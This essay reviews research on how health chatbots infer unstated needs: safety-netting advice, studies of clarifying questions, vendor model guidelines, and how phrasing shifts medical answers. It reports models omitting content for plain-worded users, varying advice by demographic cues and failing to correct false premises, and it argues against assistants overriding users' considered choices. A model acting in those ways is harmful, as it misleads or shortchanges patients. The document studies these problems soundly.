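
Doctors routinely give conditional answers by telling patients which later signs mean they should get help. This is called safety-netting. *Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to Roger Neighbour. In 1987, he suggested that GPs making a preliminary diagnosis ask themselves what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then.

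For an otherwise healthy person with suspected food poisoning, a doctor might expect the vomiting to ease within a day or two. Signs that the doctor was wrong include being unable to keep any fluid down, severe belly pain, confusion or a change in breathing. The patient should then get urgent care instead of waiting the full two days.

These conditions mostly concern things that have not happened yet. No question can establish tonight whether the patient's breathing will change by morning, so the advice is necessary even after a thorough interview. The diabetes and the missed injection, however, are already facts. A doctor normally asks about such facts when taking the history and uses safety-netting for what remains uncertain. A chatbot that puts everything into conditions is using safety-netting to cover facts that a doctor would normally ask about.

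Friedemann Smith and colleagues reviewed 95 documents, from trials to opinion pieces, and made 15 recommendations. The main ones are to:

- explain the probable diagnosis, how uncertain it is and how the illness usually develops;
- name specific signs that should cause concern;
- give practical instructions for self-care;
- adapt the advice to the patient's own worries and circumstances;
- provide something the patient can look at again later;
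- check that the patient understands and agrees with the plan;
- invite the patient to come back, even with the same symptoms.

The invitation matters because some patients fear that doctors will think they are wasting the doctor's time. A demonstration can also be clearer than a spoken or written description, as parents found with the tumbler test, in which they press a glass against a rash to check whether it fades. *Safety-netting strategies for primary and emergency care*, based on work with patients, carers and clinicians in Sweden, adds that clinicians should anticipate questions that people will think of only after they get home.

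### What trials of safety-netting measured

The evidence for these recommendations is thin. Of the 64 research articles in Friedemann Smith and colleagues' review, 36 were qualitative and only two were randomised trials. The review describes patients who did not realise they had received safety-netting advice, or who felt the doctor was dismissing them. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* notes that ethics committees might reject a trial that withheld the advice, since guidelines already recommend it.

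*Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children* (Burvenich, Bos and colleagues, 2024) combines 30 studies from high-income countries. Compared with usual care, paper leaflets were associated with 34% lower odds of an antibiotic prescription and 26% lower odds of a return visit, though the researchers rate the certainty of the prescribing result as very low. Videos, websites and spoken safety-netting advice seemed to improve parents' knowledge, but leaflets did not clearly do so.

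Some of the studies tested delayed prescriptions, which parents are supposed to use only if the child does not get better. In one study of 284 participants, among families who received a leaflet, the odds of using antibiotics were about one hundredth as high with a delayed prescription as with one for immediate use. Most parents can evidently hold off when an instruction depends on a condition. This result does not show whether parents whose child got worse also followed the doctor's instructions.

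In two studies, doctors who used leaflets and also asked about parents' concerns unexpectedly prescribed more antibiotics than doctors who gave usual care. Perhaps they thought worried parents were asking for a prescription.

For a chatbot, the most important outcome would be whether seriously ill people get help sooner, which the main results do not cover. The fall in return visits is also hard to interpret. It is good if the avoided visits were unnecessary, but safety-netting is supposed to bring some patients back.

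### The case for and against breadth

A broad answer gives something useful to people who never send a second message. In a pilot of *MonitrLLM* (2026), a system for evaluating chatbots with the people who use them, 38.5% of conversations ended after the first exchange. Participants reported a failure in 12.0% of these and in 30.0% of the longer conversations, which suggests that many people stopped because they had what they wanted. But some may have reported no failure because they didn't notice one, as could happen with someone who wrongly believes they have food poisoning.

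People can also learn terms for their next question from a broad answer. In one of Google's studies, a woman asked about treatments for perimenopause, the years leading up to menopause, and then about the risks and benefits of hormone replacement therapy. She may have already known of the therapy, but people often followed up on topics the chatbot had suggested. The vomiting patient could likewise learn the word "ketones" from a conditional answer and ask how to test for them.

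The main objection to a broad answer is that the reader has to choose among the possibilities. The Oxford participants did this little better than chance, even with only about two conditions per conversation. Readers may also stop before they reach the part that applies to them, and each added possibility makes that more likely. The earlier estimate of the loss from a broad answer therefore depends on where the warnings appear in the reply.

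### Google's studies of questions and answers together

Sayres and colleagues looked for a way to combine the two in four studies with 163 participants, published in October 2025. They developed the Wayfinding AI, a version of Google's Gemini that asks for context. In the first three studies, 33 people in total used prototypes to explore their own health questions during hour-long interviews.

The first study involved ten people who wanted to know what was causing their symptoms. One prototype chatbot answered immediately and put questions underneath its answer. The other asked questions for at least four turns before it suggested any causes. Eight of the ten preferred to wait for the answer. One said it gave them more confidence that the chatbot "wants to know more before jumping right into an answer".

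A published conversation with an early prototype shows that users may not answer every question an assistant asks. The user asked about the normal range for platelets, the blood cells that help clotting. The prototype asked three questions in each reply, and the user answered only one each time. The user ignored the last question in the first reply, which was about medical conditions and medicines. When medicines came up again three replies later, the user mentioned taking hydroxyurea, a drug that lowers platelet counts. An assistant that asks several questions at once should probably put the most important one first.

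The second study had 11 participants, some of whom wanted information about treatment or diet instead of the cause of a symptom. Six preferred the Wayfinding AI and three preferred the ordinary model. But only one of ten people directly answered the Wayfinding AI's questions. The others changed the subject, asked for more detail about part of the answer, or corrected the chatbot. Some had not noticed the questions, which varied in position within long replies. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider".

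Sayres and colleagues mainly blame the length of the replies and the inconsistent position of the questions. That is plausible, because nine of ten people in the first study answered at least one question from the prototype that gave its answer first, so answering first does not necessarily stop people from replying. However, the second study also included different kinds of health question, which may have given people less reason to reply. When the interviewers asked about length, participants tended to say they valued the longer answers, even though they had skimmed them.

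For the third study, the researchers always put the questions at the end of the reply and tested two layouts with 12 people. One layout showed everything in a single column, while the other kept the questions in the main conversation and moved the current answer to a panel on the right. Six people preferred the two columns because the exchange felt more natural, and four found a single column less confusing. In one variant, users had to click to open the answer, and some did not realise that they could. Everyone preferred having the answer visible from the start.

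### The comparison with an ordinary chatbot

The fourth study compared the final Wayfinding AI with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no special instructions to seek context. In the study, 130 adults in the United States who were not health professionals discussed their own health question with both chatbots, in random order, for at least three minutes each. The Wayfinding AI asked a question in about 96% of its first replies, compared with about 10% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

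Participants rated their satisfaction after using each chatbot and compared the two directly at the end.

| Measure | Satisfaction ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Higher for Wayfinding AI | Favoured Wayfinding AI |
| Relevance of its questions | Higher for Wayfinding AI | Favoured Wayfinding AI |
| Tailoring to the person's situation | Higher for Wayfinding AI | Favoured Wayfinding AI |
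| Understanding of the person's goal | Higher for Wayfinding AI | Favoured Wayfinding AI |
| Efficiency | Higher for Wayfinding AI | Neutral |
| Ease of use | No significant difference | Neutral |
| Help in achieving the goal | Not asked | Neutral |
| Choice for a future topic | Not asked | Neutral |

According to the paper's introduction, people significantly preferred the Wayfinding AI for efficiency, but the results show a significant difference in efficiency only in the separate satisfaction ratings. The comparison of how relevant each system's questions were is also weak, because the baseline hardly asked any.

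The neutral result for future use is harder to reconcile with the favourable ratings. People may have appreciated the tailored conversation without thinking it worth the trouble every time. An average near zero can also result from two groups with opposite preferences, and some people in the earlier interviews had wanted a full answer straight away.

The study cannot show how much of the benefit came from asking questions, because the Wayfinding AI also used the two-column layout while the baseline used a single column. The researchers also did not test whether either chatbot's information was accurate or whether anyone's health improved. They told participants not to treat the replies as advice or act on them.

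### Symptoms and other health questions

Asking questions appeared to help less when people were not trying to explain a symptom. The fourth study included both questions about symptoms, such as "a cough that won't go away", and requests for general information, for instance about the keto diet. Conversations about symptoms averaged 4.96 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with the baseline. Those about other topics averaged 3.43 and 4.44 turns respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

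Longer conversations are not necessarily better, and the satisfaction results combine both kinds of topic. The interviews provide some further support, because people in the second study who preferred the ordinary model tended to say that their question needed little narrowing down. A likely explanation is that the cause of a cough depends on facts about the person, while much of the information about a diet applies to everyone. General information about a keto diet could still be dangerous for someone who takes insulin, so an assistant needs to check for the few facts that create such risks.

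### Feeling understood and checking less

High satisfaction may come with a new risk. *Is That Clear?*, the experiment in which clarifying questions made people feel better understood, also tested whether participants noticed mistakes. Each of the 180 participants considered three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, and two of the three recommendations broke a stated requirement. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences.

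*Is That Clear?* found that people who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading the recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the rest. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, while the others accepted 39%. They also accepted more of the correct ones, so they had become more accepting in general.

Mistakes were especially easy to miss when they concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. For example, a participant might say they wanted to install the lock themselves, and the assistant would recommend one they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive when they needed it within a week. People accepted 60% of recommendations with this kind of mistake, compared with 43% of those with a mistake on a topic the assistant had not raised.

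The recommendations also matched the preferences people had just expressed, so that match may explain the effect as much as the questions do. The decisions had no real consequences, and a frightened patient might read more carefully. Still, a chatbot that has asked about diabetes should not assume the user will check the rest of its advice. Any warning signs should be prominent in the reply that follows the questions.

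### Whether people answer clarifying questions

Before chatbots became common, researchers studied clarifying questions mainly in search engines and online shops. In 2019, Microsoft's Bing displayed such questions above some search results, with up to five answers to click. *MIMICS* (Zamani, Quispe and colleagues, 2020) provides data on 414,362 searches, each with one clarifying question. Only 71,188 of the questions, or 17%, received any clicks, although Bing had shown each at least ten times. The researchers warn that their sample does not represent Bing's overall click rate.

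In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) analyzed 74.6 million occasions when Bing showed a clarifying question. People clicked more often after a long search, and 64% more often when they had typed a full question instead of keywords. Specific wording such as "Who are you shopping for?" also attracted more clicks than "What would you like to know about...?" Chatbot users tend to write in sentences, so they may be more willing to reply than the overall figures suggest.

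People were about half as likely to click on a clarifying question when a search term had several meanings as when it covered several aspects of one topic. The researchers suggest that people skipped the question because the first result often matched the most common meaning. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) notes that skipping is easy on a search page because the results are right below the question, whereas a voice assistant must either ask or answer. A text chatbot can do both, as the Wayfinding AI did with its two columns.

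Shoppers were much more patient in an experiment with an immediate reward. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) gave paid participants a product to find by answering a system's questions with "yes", "no" or "not sure". The system updated a grid of 16 products after every answer. People answered an average of 11.4 questions per product when the system replaced their wrong answers with correct ones, and 21 when it used their real answers, because mistakes made the product harder to find.

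Between 12% and 17% of the answers were wrong, even though participants had just read the product description. A few questions accounted for most of the errors. When the system used people's real answers, 34% said they stopped because they were tired of answering, compared with 14% in the version that corrected for mistakes. A badly worded question therefore does more harm than wasting one reply, since the wrong answer can lead to further questions.

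The quality of the questions also matters in web search. In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found that low- and medium-quality questions did harm, and that people may be better off searching without them.

Language models can now write better questions, but people may not answer them. In Siro, Yuan and colleagues' *AGENT-CQ* (2026), questions written by a model improved search results more than questions written by people. The replies came partly from a model playing a cooperative user, so the improvement is little evidence of how patient real users would be.

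Some evidence on people's willingness to answer clarifying questions is encouraging. In *Is That Clear?*, only 17% of those who answered questions agreed that it took extra effort, though they had just two multiple-choice questions per task and could not skip them. In the study by Lee and colleagues, health professionals searching patient records left only two of the system's 42 requests for clarification unresolved, both at the end of a session. When the system suggested questions they might ask next, they took up about a third of the suggestions (60 of 183). But they had to clarify their requests to get the data they wanted, and someone who already has a full page of advice has less reason to reply.

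## Inferring what a person means without asking

An assistant cannot ask about everything, and many people ignore the questions it does ask. It therefore has to infer much of what they mean, as listeners do in any conversation.

### What listeners infer from speech and silence

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how listeners do this in *Logic and Conversation*, which appeared in 1975. Under his cooperative principle, people normally contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He broke this down into four groups of maxims:

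- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Listeners assume that speakers follow these maxims and use that assumption to work out what they mean. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The remark would be irrelevant if the garage were closed or had no petrol, so the driver infers that he can probably fill up there. Grice called this kind of unstated meaning an implicature.

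Listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. If an estate agent says a flat has two bedrooms, buyers assume it doesn't have three. By the same reasoning, someone who reports only vomiting is presumably otherwise well.

This inference works only if the speaker would have mentioned an illness, which requires knowing that it is relevant. The vomiting patient is fully cooperative in Grice's sense but doesn't know that the insulin matters.

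Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that one sender in ten has a relevant long-term condition. If 80% of those people would mention it unprompted, the probability that a sender has such a condition falls from 10% to about 2% when the message doesn't mention one. If 10% would mention it, the probability falls only to about 9%. An assistant can therefore learn something when a message doesn't mention blood in the vomit, which most people would report, but very little when it doesn't mention diabetes.

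Users make the same kind of inference about a chatbot's replies. Someone who reads a page about fluids and rest may conclude that nothing else matters. A tenant who asks for a mould cleaner and gets a product name may assume that cleaning is a sensible solution. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that leading models corrected false assumptions in questions about cancer less than half the time. A patient could easily take the lack of a correction as agreement.

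### Four sources of inference

An assistant can infer what a person means from the wording of the request, earlier turns in the conversation, stored information about the user, and what most people mean by such a request. Each source helps fill in some missing details but is misleading about others.

Wording is most useful when it describes the problem. "Shot" indicates an injected medicine, and mould that "keeps returning" suggests a source of damp. Wording also hints at a person's age, education or first language, but these hints are much less reliable and rarely enough to establish what the person needs.

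Earlier turns can supply the missing fact, for example if the patient asked about insulin pens ten minutes before mentioning the vomiting. But it can be hard to tell whether the subject has changed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to lean towards assuming earlier context still applies when that is plausible.

Many chatbots also store notes about their users. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", a name shared by at least three teams. If the assistant has a note that the user supports the San Francisco Giants, it can answer at once, and otherwise it should ask. A note about diabetes from a conversation last month would solve most of the vomiting case. But the note could be out of date, or it could be based on a question the user asked about their father's insulin. Mentioning the diabetes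 in the reply would be safer than relying on it silently, because the user could then correct the mistake.

When the assistant has no other information, it can assume that the person wants what most people would want. This usually works for goals, because nearly everyone who is vomiting wants to stop and to know whether it is serious. It works poorly for facts about an individual, such as whether they have diabetes, because most people don't and the assistant would always miss the minority who do.

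### Stating a working assumption

If the assistant states its assumptions, the user can correct them. *PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) describes a system that answers questions from public datasets. When a user asks how many adults in the United States have high blood pressure, the system proposes to read "adults" as people aged 18 and older and "high blood pressure" as diagnosed hypertension with a reading of at least 140/90, then asks the user to confirm.

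A journalist writing about pensioners would see that the age range is wrong, but would probably accept the definition of high blood pressure, because it looks precise and they have no reason to doubt it. However, the main American cardiology guideline lowered its threshold to 130/80 in 2017, which raised the share of adults with high blood pressure from about a third to nearly half. The word "diagnosed" also leaves out everyone who has the condition without knowing it. The journalist would therefore have approved a figure that could be far too low for the story.

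People can generally check assumptions about their own situation and goals, but not technical ones. An assistant can make a technical assumption easier to check by stating its consequence. In this case, it could say that it has counted only people with a diagnosis and a reading of 140/90 or more, and that the lower American threshold would give a much higher number. The journalist would then have a reason to ask which figure other newspapers use, without needing to know any cardiology.

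Mistakes of this kind are also hard to notice afterwards, because a program can run without errors on the wrong definition. When Montazeri and colleagues removed the component that clarifies the question, the reports got worse, but the system did not break down as it did without its search or analysis component.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the assistant to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. When the intent is unclear, the assistant should give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate. It should normally attempt the task and say what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too ambiguous or difficult.

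Several worked examples show how OpenAI wants models to apply this.

| Request | Preferred reply |
|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to cover a different Rochester |
| The Giants' roster, with no clue to the team | Ask which team |
| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories |
| What the pills in a blurry photograph are for | Ask for the name of the medicine |
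| Translate a program, with only code in the reply | Translate it without asking |

The pill example is the clearest, because a wrong guess could hurt someone and the user may be able to read the label. The Valentine's card fits the general rule less well. A first draft would take the user almost no effort to read, and they could see at once what was wrong with it. OpenAI says a completely generic card would not really advance the conversation, but a draft followed by the same questions seems at least as useful as the questions alone.

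OpenAI says its assistant should consider how to help with a user's long-term goals, but must not independently pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. The assistant can therefore offer advice about a need it infers, but can't act on it without permission. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, for instance, it can suggest ways to approach the colleague but must never send a message on its own initiative. It may also push back politely if a request seems to go against the user's interests, as long as it respects the user's final decision.

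The rules also have different levels of authority. Nobody can override the instruction to consider intent, but the advice on when to ask questions is a default that users and developers can change, even implicitly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* includes a ready-made instruction that developers can use to have the model respond to ambiguous questions by asking up to three precise questions or presenting two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the guidance on underspecified instructions matters especially for agents, which have to fill in details on their own while controlling the effects of their actions.

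OpenAI has revised the *Model Spec* twice since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision clarifies, among other things, how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This appears to be the closest either revision comes to addressing misframed requests, although many such requests contain no false statement.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes a person's immediate request from their final goals. The model should read the request neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument changed. The model should also consider the final goals. A programmer who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so the model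 should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them. The constitution also warns against assuming too much about what people "really" want, and recommends asking when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

The two companies seem to want much the same behaviour, though OpenAI says more about weighing whether to ask a question or risk a wrong guess, and Anthropic says more about what lies behind a request. Neither approach helps if the model doesn't notice that it is guessing. OpenAI's exception for serious mistakes would cover the vomiting message, but only if the model already suspects that the cause might not be food poisoning. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

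### How phrasing changes the advice

The *Model Spec* says that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, but research on medical questions suggests that they sometimes do. Earlier experiments with ChatGPT Health found that mentioning, for example, that a relative had played down the symptoms could change borderline recommendations.

Yun and colleagues tested how models answer leading questions about treatments. They took treatments and conditions from 368 systematic reviews, which combine the results of several trials. They then wrote matching positive and negative questions, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Eight models answered each question using the same trial summaries, and another model judged what each answer concluded about the treatment's effect.

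A model's two conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time on average when it answered the same positive question twice, and 72.0% of the time when one question was positive and the other negative. The gap was wider in four-turn conversations where the user kept pressing the same view, with 78.4% agreement for repeated questions and 70.7% for opposite ones.

Leading questions therefore made a real but fairly small difference, and the models' inconsistency when nothing had changed was a larger problem. The questions in some pairs also call for different evidence, since one study can show benefit and another harm. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the effect was largest for "How effective is X?" and "How ineffective is X?", which the same evidence should answer.

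Yun and colleagues also cite Gourabathina and colleagues (2025), who changed the tone, syntax and demographic details of patients' messages. These changes shifted the models' treatment recommendations by 7% to 9% on average. A shift caused by tone or syntax is hard to defend unless the wording reflects something about the illness. But age and sex should sometimes affect treatment, so not all of the shift can be counted as error.

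*MIRA* tests whether differently worded questions get equally informative answers. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 60 low-risk health questions and wrote versions in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial styles, and with wording typical of high or low health literacy. The low-literacy versions were less technical and less structured. Further variations brought the total to 4,320 prompts, which they gave to five models. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how much important content was missing, with higher scores meaning more was missing.

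The low-literacy wording raised the score by an average of 0.117 points. The answers also gave less concrete guidance. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers, so the problem was omission. A colloquial style alone did not increase the omissions. People can apparently write casually without getting a less complete answer, but the answer may leave more out if they write vaguely or without medical terms.

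The effect was consistent across all five models but small. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.79 points, more than six times the size of the effect. The scoring may also have been too strict in some cases. One of the original questions was how osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone, become more active after menopause. A person who asks in everyday language why bones get weaker may not need the word "osteoclast", but the scorer used the same checklist for both versions.

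Xu and colleagues hypothesize that models may take simple wording as a sign of low expertise and cut medical content along with the jargon. But in English, citing a medical authority in the question raised the omission score by 0.116 points, almost as much as low-literacy wording did. This result fits the hypothesis poorly, because citing an authority would normally make the user seem better informed.

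### Simpler words without less information

Someone who writes in plain language probably wants a plain reply, but not necessarily one with fewer facts. "Go to hospital if you can't keep any fluid down" is easy to understand and makes clear when to act. "See a doctor if you don't feel better" is just as easy to read, but leaves out the sign to look for.

Even careful researchers can lose content when they simplify. Yun and colleagues reworded a question about "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" for "uterine carcinosarcoma" as one about "treatment after surgery" for "womb cancer". The new version doesn't specify the treatments or the type of womb cancer, which is rare and aggressive. "Radiotherapy or chemotherapy after surgery for a rare, fast-growing womb cancer" would have kept more of the meaning in words most people know.

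In that study, plain wording did not significantly change how often the answers agreed. This doesn't contradict *MIRA*, because two answers can reach the same conclusion even if one leaves out more detail. The models also received the relevant trial summaries regardless of wording, whereas a chatbot that has to search for its own sources might find worse ones when the user doesn't know the medical term.

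Xu and colleagues tried to separate language from content by telling the models to match the user's style but keep the medical information the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6's omission score fell by 0.184 points and Qwen3.6-Plus's by 0.128, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 0.054. These averages over all the prompts show that some models gave fuller answers, but not that the difference between high- and low-literacy wording shrank.

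### The argument for serving the need

Many of the choices in this area depend on whether an assistant should aim at what a person asks for or at what would help them. The argument for the need goes like this:

1. People ask for help because they want to achieve something, and the request is a means to that end.
2. Choosing the right request takes knowledge that non-experts often lack, so some requests would not achieve what the person wants.
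3. An assistant can sometimes tell when this has happened.
4. In those cases, a reply aimed at the need leaves the person better off, by their own standards, than a reply to the literal request.
5. An assistant should give the reply that leaves the person better off by their own standards.

So when an assistant can tell that what someone asks for won't meet their need, it should address the need. The vomiting patient is a strong example because they want to recover safely, advice for food poisoning would not help them do that, and they would certainly prefer to hear about the danger.

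Few people would deny that non-experts sometimes ask for the wrong thing. It is more doubtful that an assistant can recognise when this happens, or that it only has to consider what helps the person by their own standards.

### The assistant may be wrong

An assistant that looks for hidden needs will sometimes infer needs that the person doesn't have. Suppose that 5% of requests ask for something other than what the person needs, and that the assistant detects 80% of these but also wrongly suspects 10% of the rest. Only about 30% of its suspicions would be correct. If it answered a different question whenever it was suspicious, it would mostly annoy people who had asked for what they wanted.

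One reply is that a literal answer can be wrong too, because an assistant that treats "maybe food poisoning" as correct is making an assumption, even though it seems only to be following the request. A better reply is that the assistant can answer the request and then mention the possible need, so that a wrong suspicion does little harm. For example, the earlier answer named a mould cleaner and then added a sentence about leaks.

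This reply changes the conclusion of the argument. In most cases, it justifies adding to the literal answer but not replacing it. Replacing it makes sense mainly when the literal answer would be dangerous, or when there is very strong evidence that the person needs something else.

### The assistant may stereotype

When an assistant infers what a person needs, it may rely on assumptions about the kind of person who writes that way. If Xu and colleagues' hypothesis is right, models already do this when they give less information to people who use simple wording. Yun and colleagues cite research in which medical advice differed by race in response to subtle signs of a person's identity. Users can't easily object because they never see the answer someone else would have received.

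An assistant can reduce the risk by reasoning more about the problem than about the person. For example, it can tell everyone that vomiting can be dangerous for people with diabetes, because that is a fact about vomiting. But if it guesses from someone's bad writing that they won't understand blood tests, it could deprive them of something useful. OpenAI gives an everyday example, in which the assistant should not call a nurse "her" when the user hasn't mentioned the nurse's sex.

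The assistant can't entirely avoid generalising about people. A stomach ache is more likely to be caused by a heart problem in a 60-year-old man than in a teenager, so ignoring his age would be careless. Answering only the literal request would still involve generalising, because the assistant would have to decide what an ordinary person means by it. A reasonable compromise is to use personal characteristics to add a warning or a question, but not to leave out information that others would get.

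### The assistant may override a considered choice

A tenant may have already argued with the landlord for a year and decided to clean the wall and move out in spring. A patient may have decided against a treatment after long discussions with a doctor. An assistant that keeps steering them towards what it believes they need is treating their decision as a misunderstanding.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a need, properly defined, depends on the person's own goals, so overriding a considered choice doesn't serve it. This is correct but of little practical help, because the assistant usually can't see how much thought went into a request. The assistant could also use this definition to justify almost any interference by deciding that the person's real goals differ from their stated ones.

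The better protection is to limit what the assistant does. It can tell the person a fact they may not know, as a clinician does when correcting an assumption or asking why a patient has a question. It should not withhold the help they asked for to change their mind, unless that help would cause serious harm. If the person says they already know the fact, the assistant should accept that as good evidence about what they need.

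### A user who wants only the narrow answer

A user might ask, "What's the most ibuprofen I can take in a day? Just the number." The usual limit for an adult taking it without medical advice is 1,200 mg. The user might be a nurse checking a fact, or someone on a blood thinner who doesn't know that ibuprofen increases the risk of bleeding.

An assistant that replies only with the number does what the user asked, which is ideal for the nurse. If it asks what the pain feels like and how long it has lasted, it ignores a clear instruction because it has guessed at a larger problem. It could instead give the number and add one sentence saying that people who take blood thinners, are pregnant, or have had kidney disease or a stomach ulcer should ask a pharmacist first. That sentence would take the nurse about three seconds to read and might spare the other user a serious bleed.

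The last reply seems best, though it doesn't quite obey "just the number". The user asked for a short answer, but they couldn't have chosen to skip a warning they didn't know existed. However, the same reasoning could justify a warning about anything the user might not know, and a reply with ten warnings would disregard the instruction. So the assistant should include only facts that could change what the person does and prevent serious harm. If the user then writes, "I know, I'm a nurse", the assistant should leave the warning out of later answers.

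Sometimes the assistant can add such a fact without departing from the format. In OpenAI's translation example, the developer wants only code, and the preferred reply is only code. Its first line is a comment, which the computer ignores, naming the software the program is meant to run in. The developer gets a usable program and can still see what the assistant assumed.

After describing the missed insulin and the strange breathing, the vomiting patient might also want a narrow answer and write, "Just tell me what I can take to help me sleep." The assistant should start by telling them to call an ambulance and explaining that vomiting and strange breathing after missed insulin can be life-threatening. The patient can still refuse, but they can't make a considered choice to stay at home without that explanation. The assistant should not name a sleeping pill, even with a warning, because a sedative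 could stop the patient from noticing that they are getting worse.
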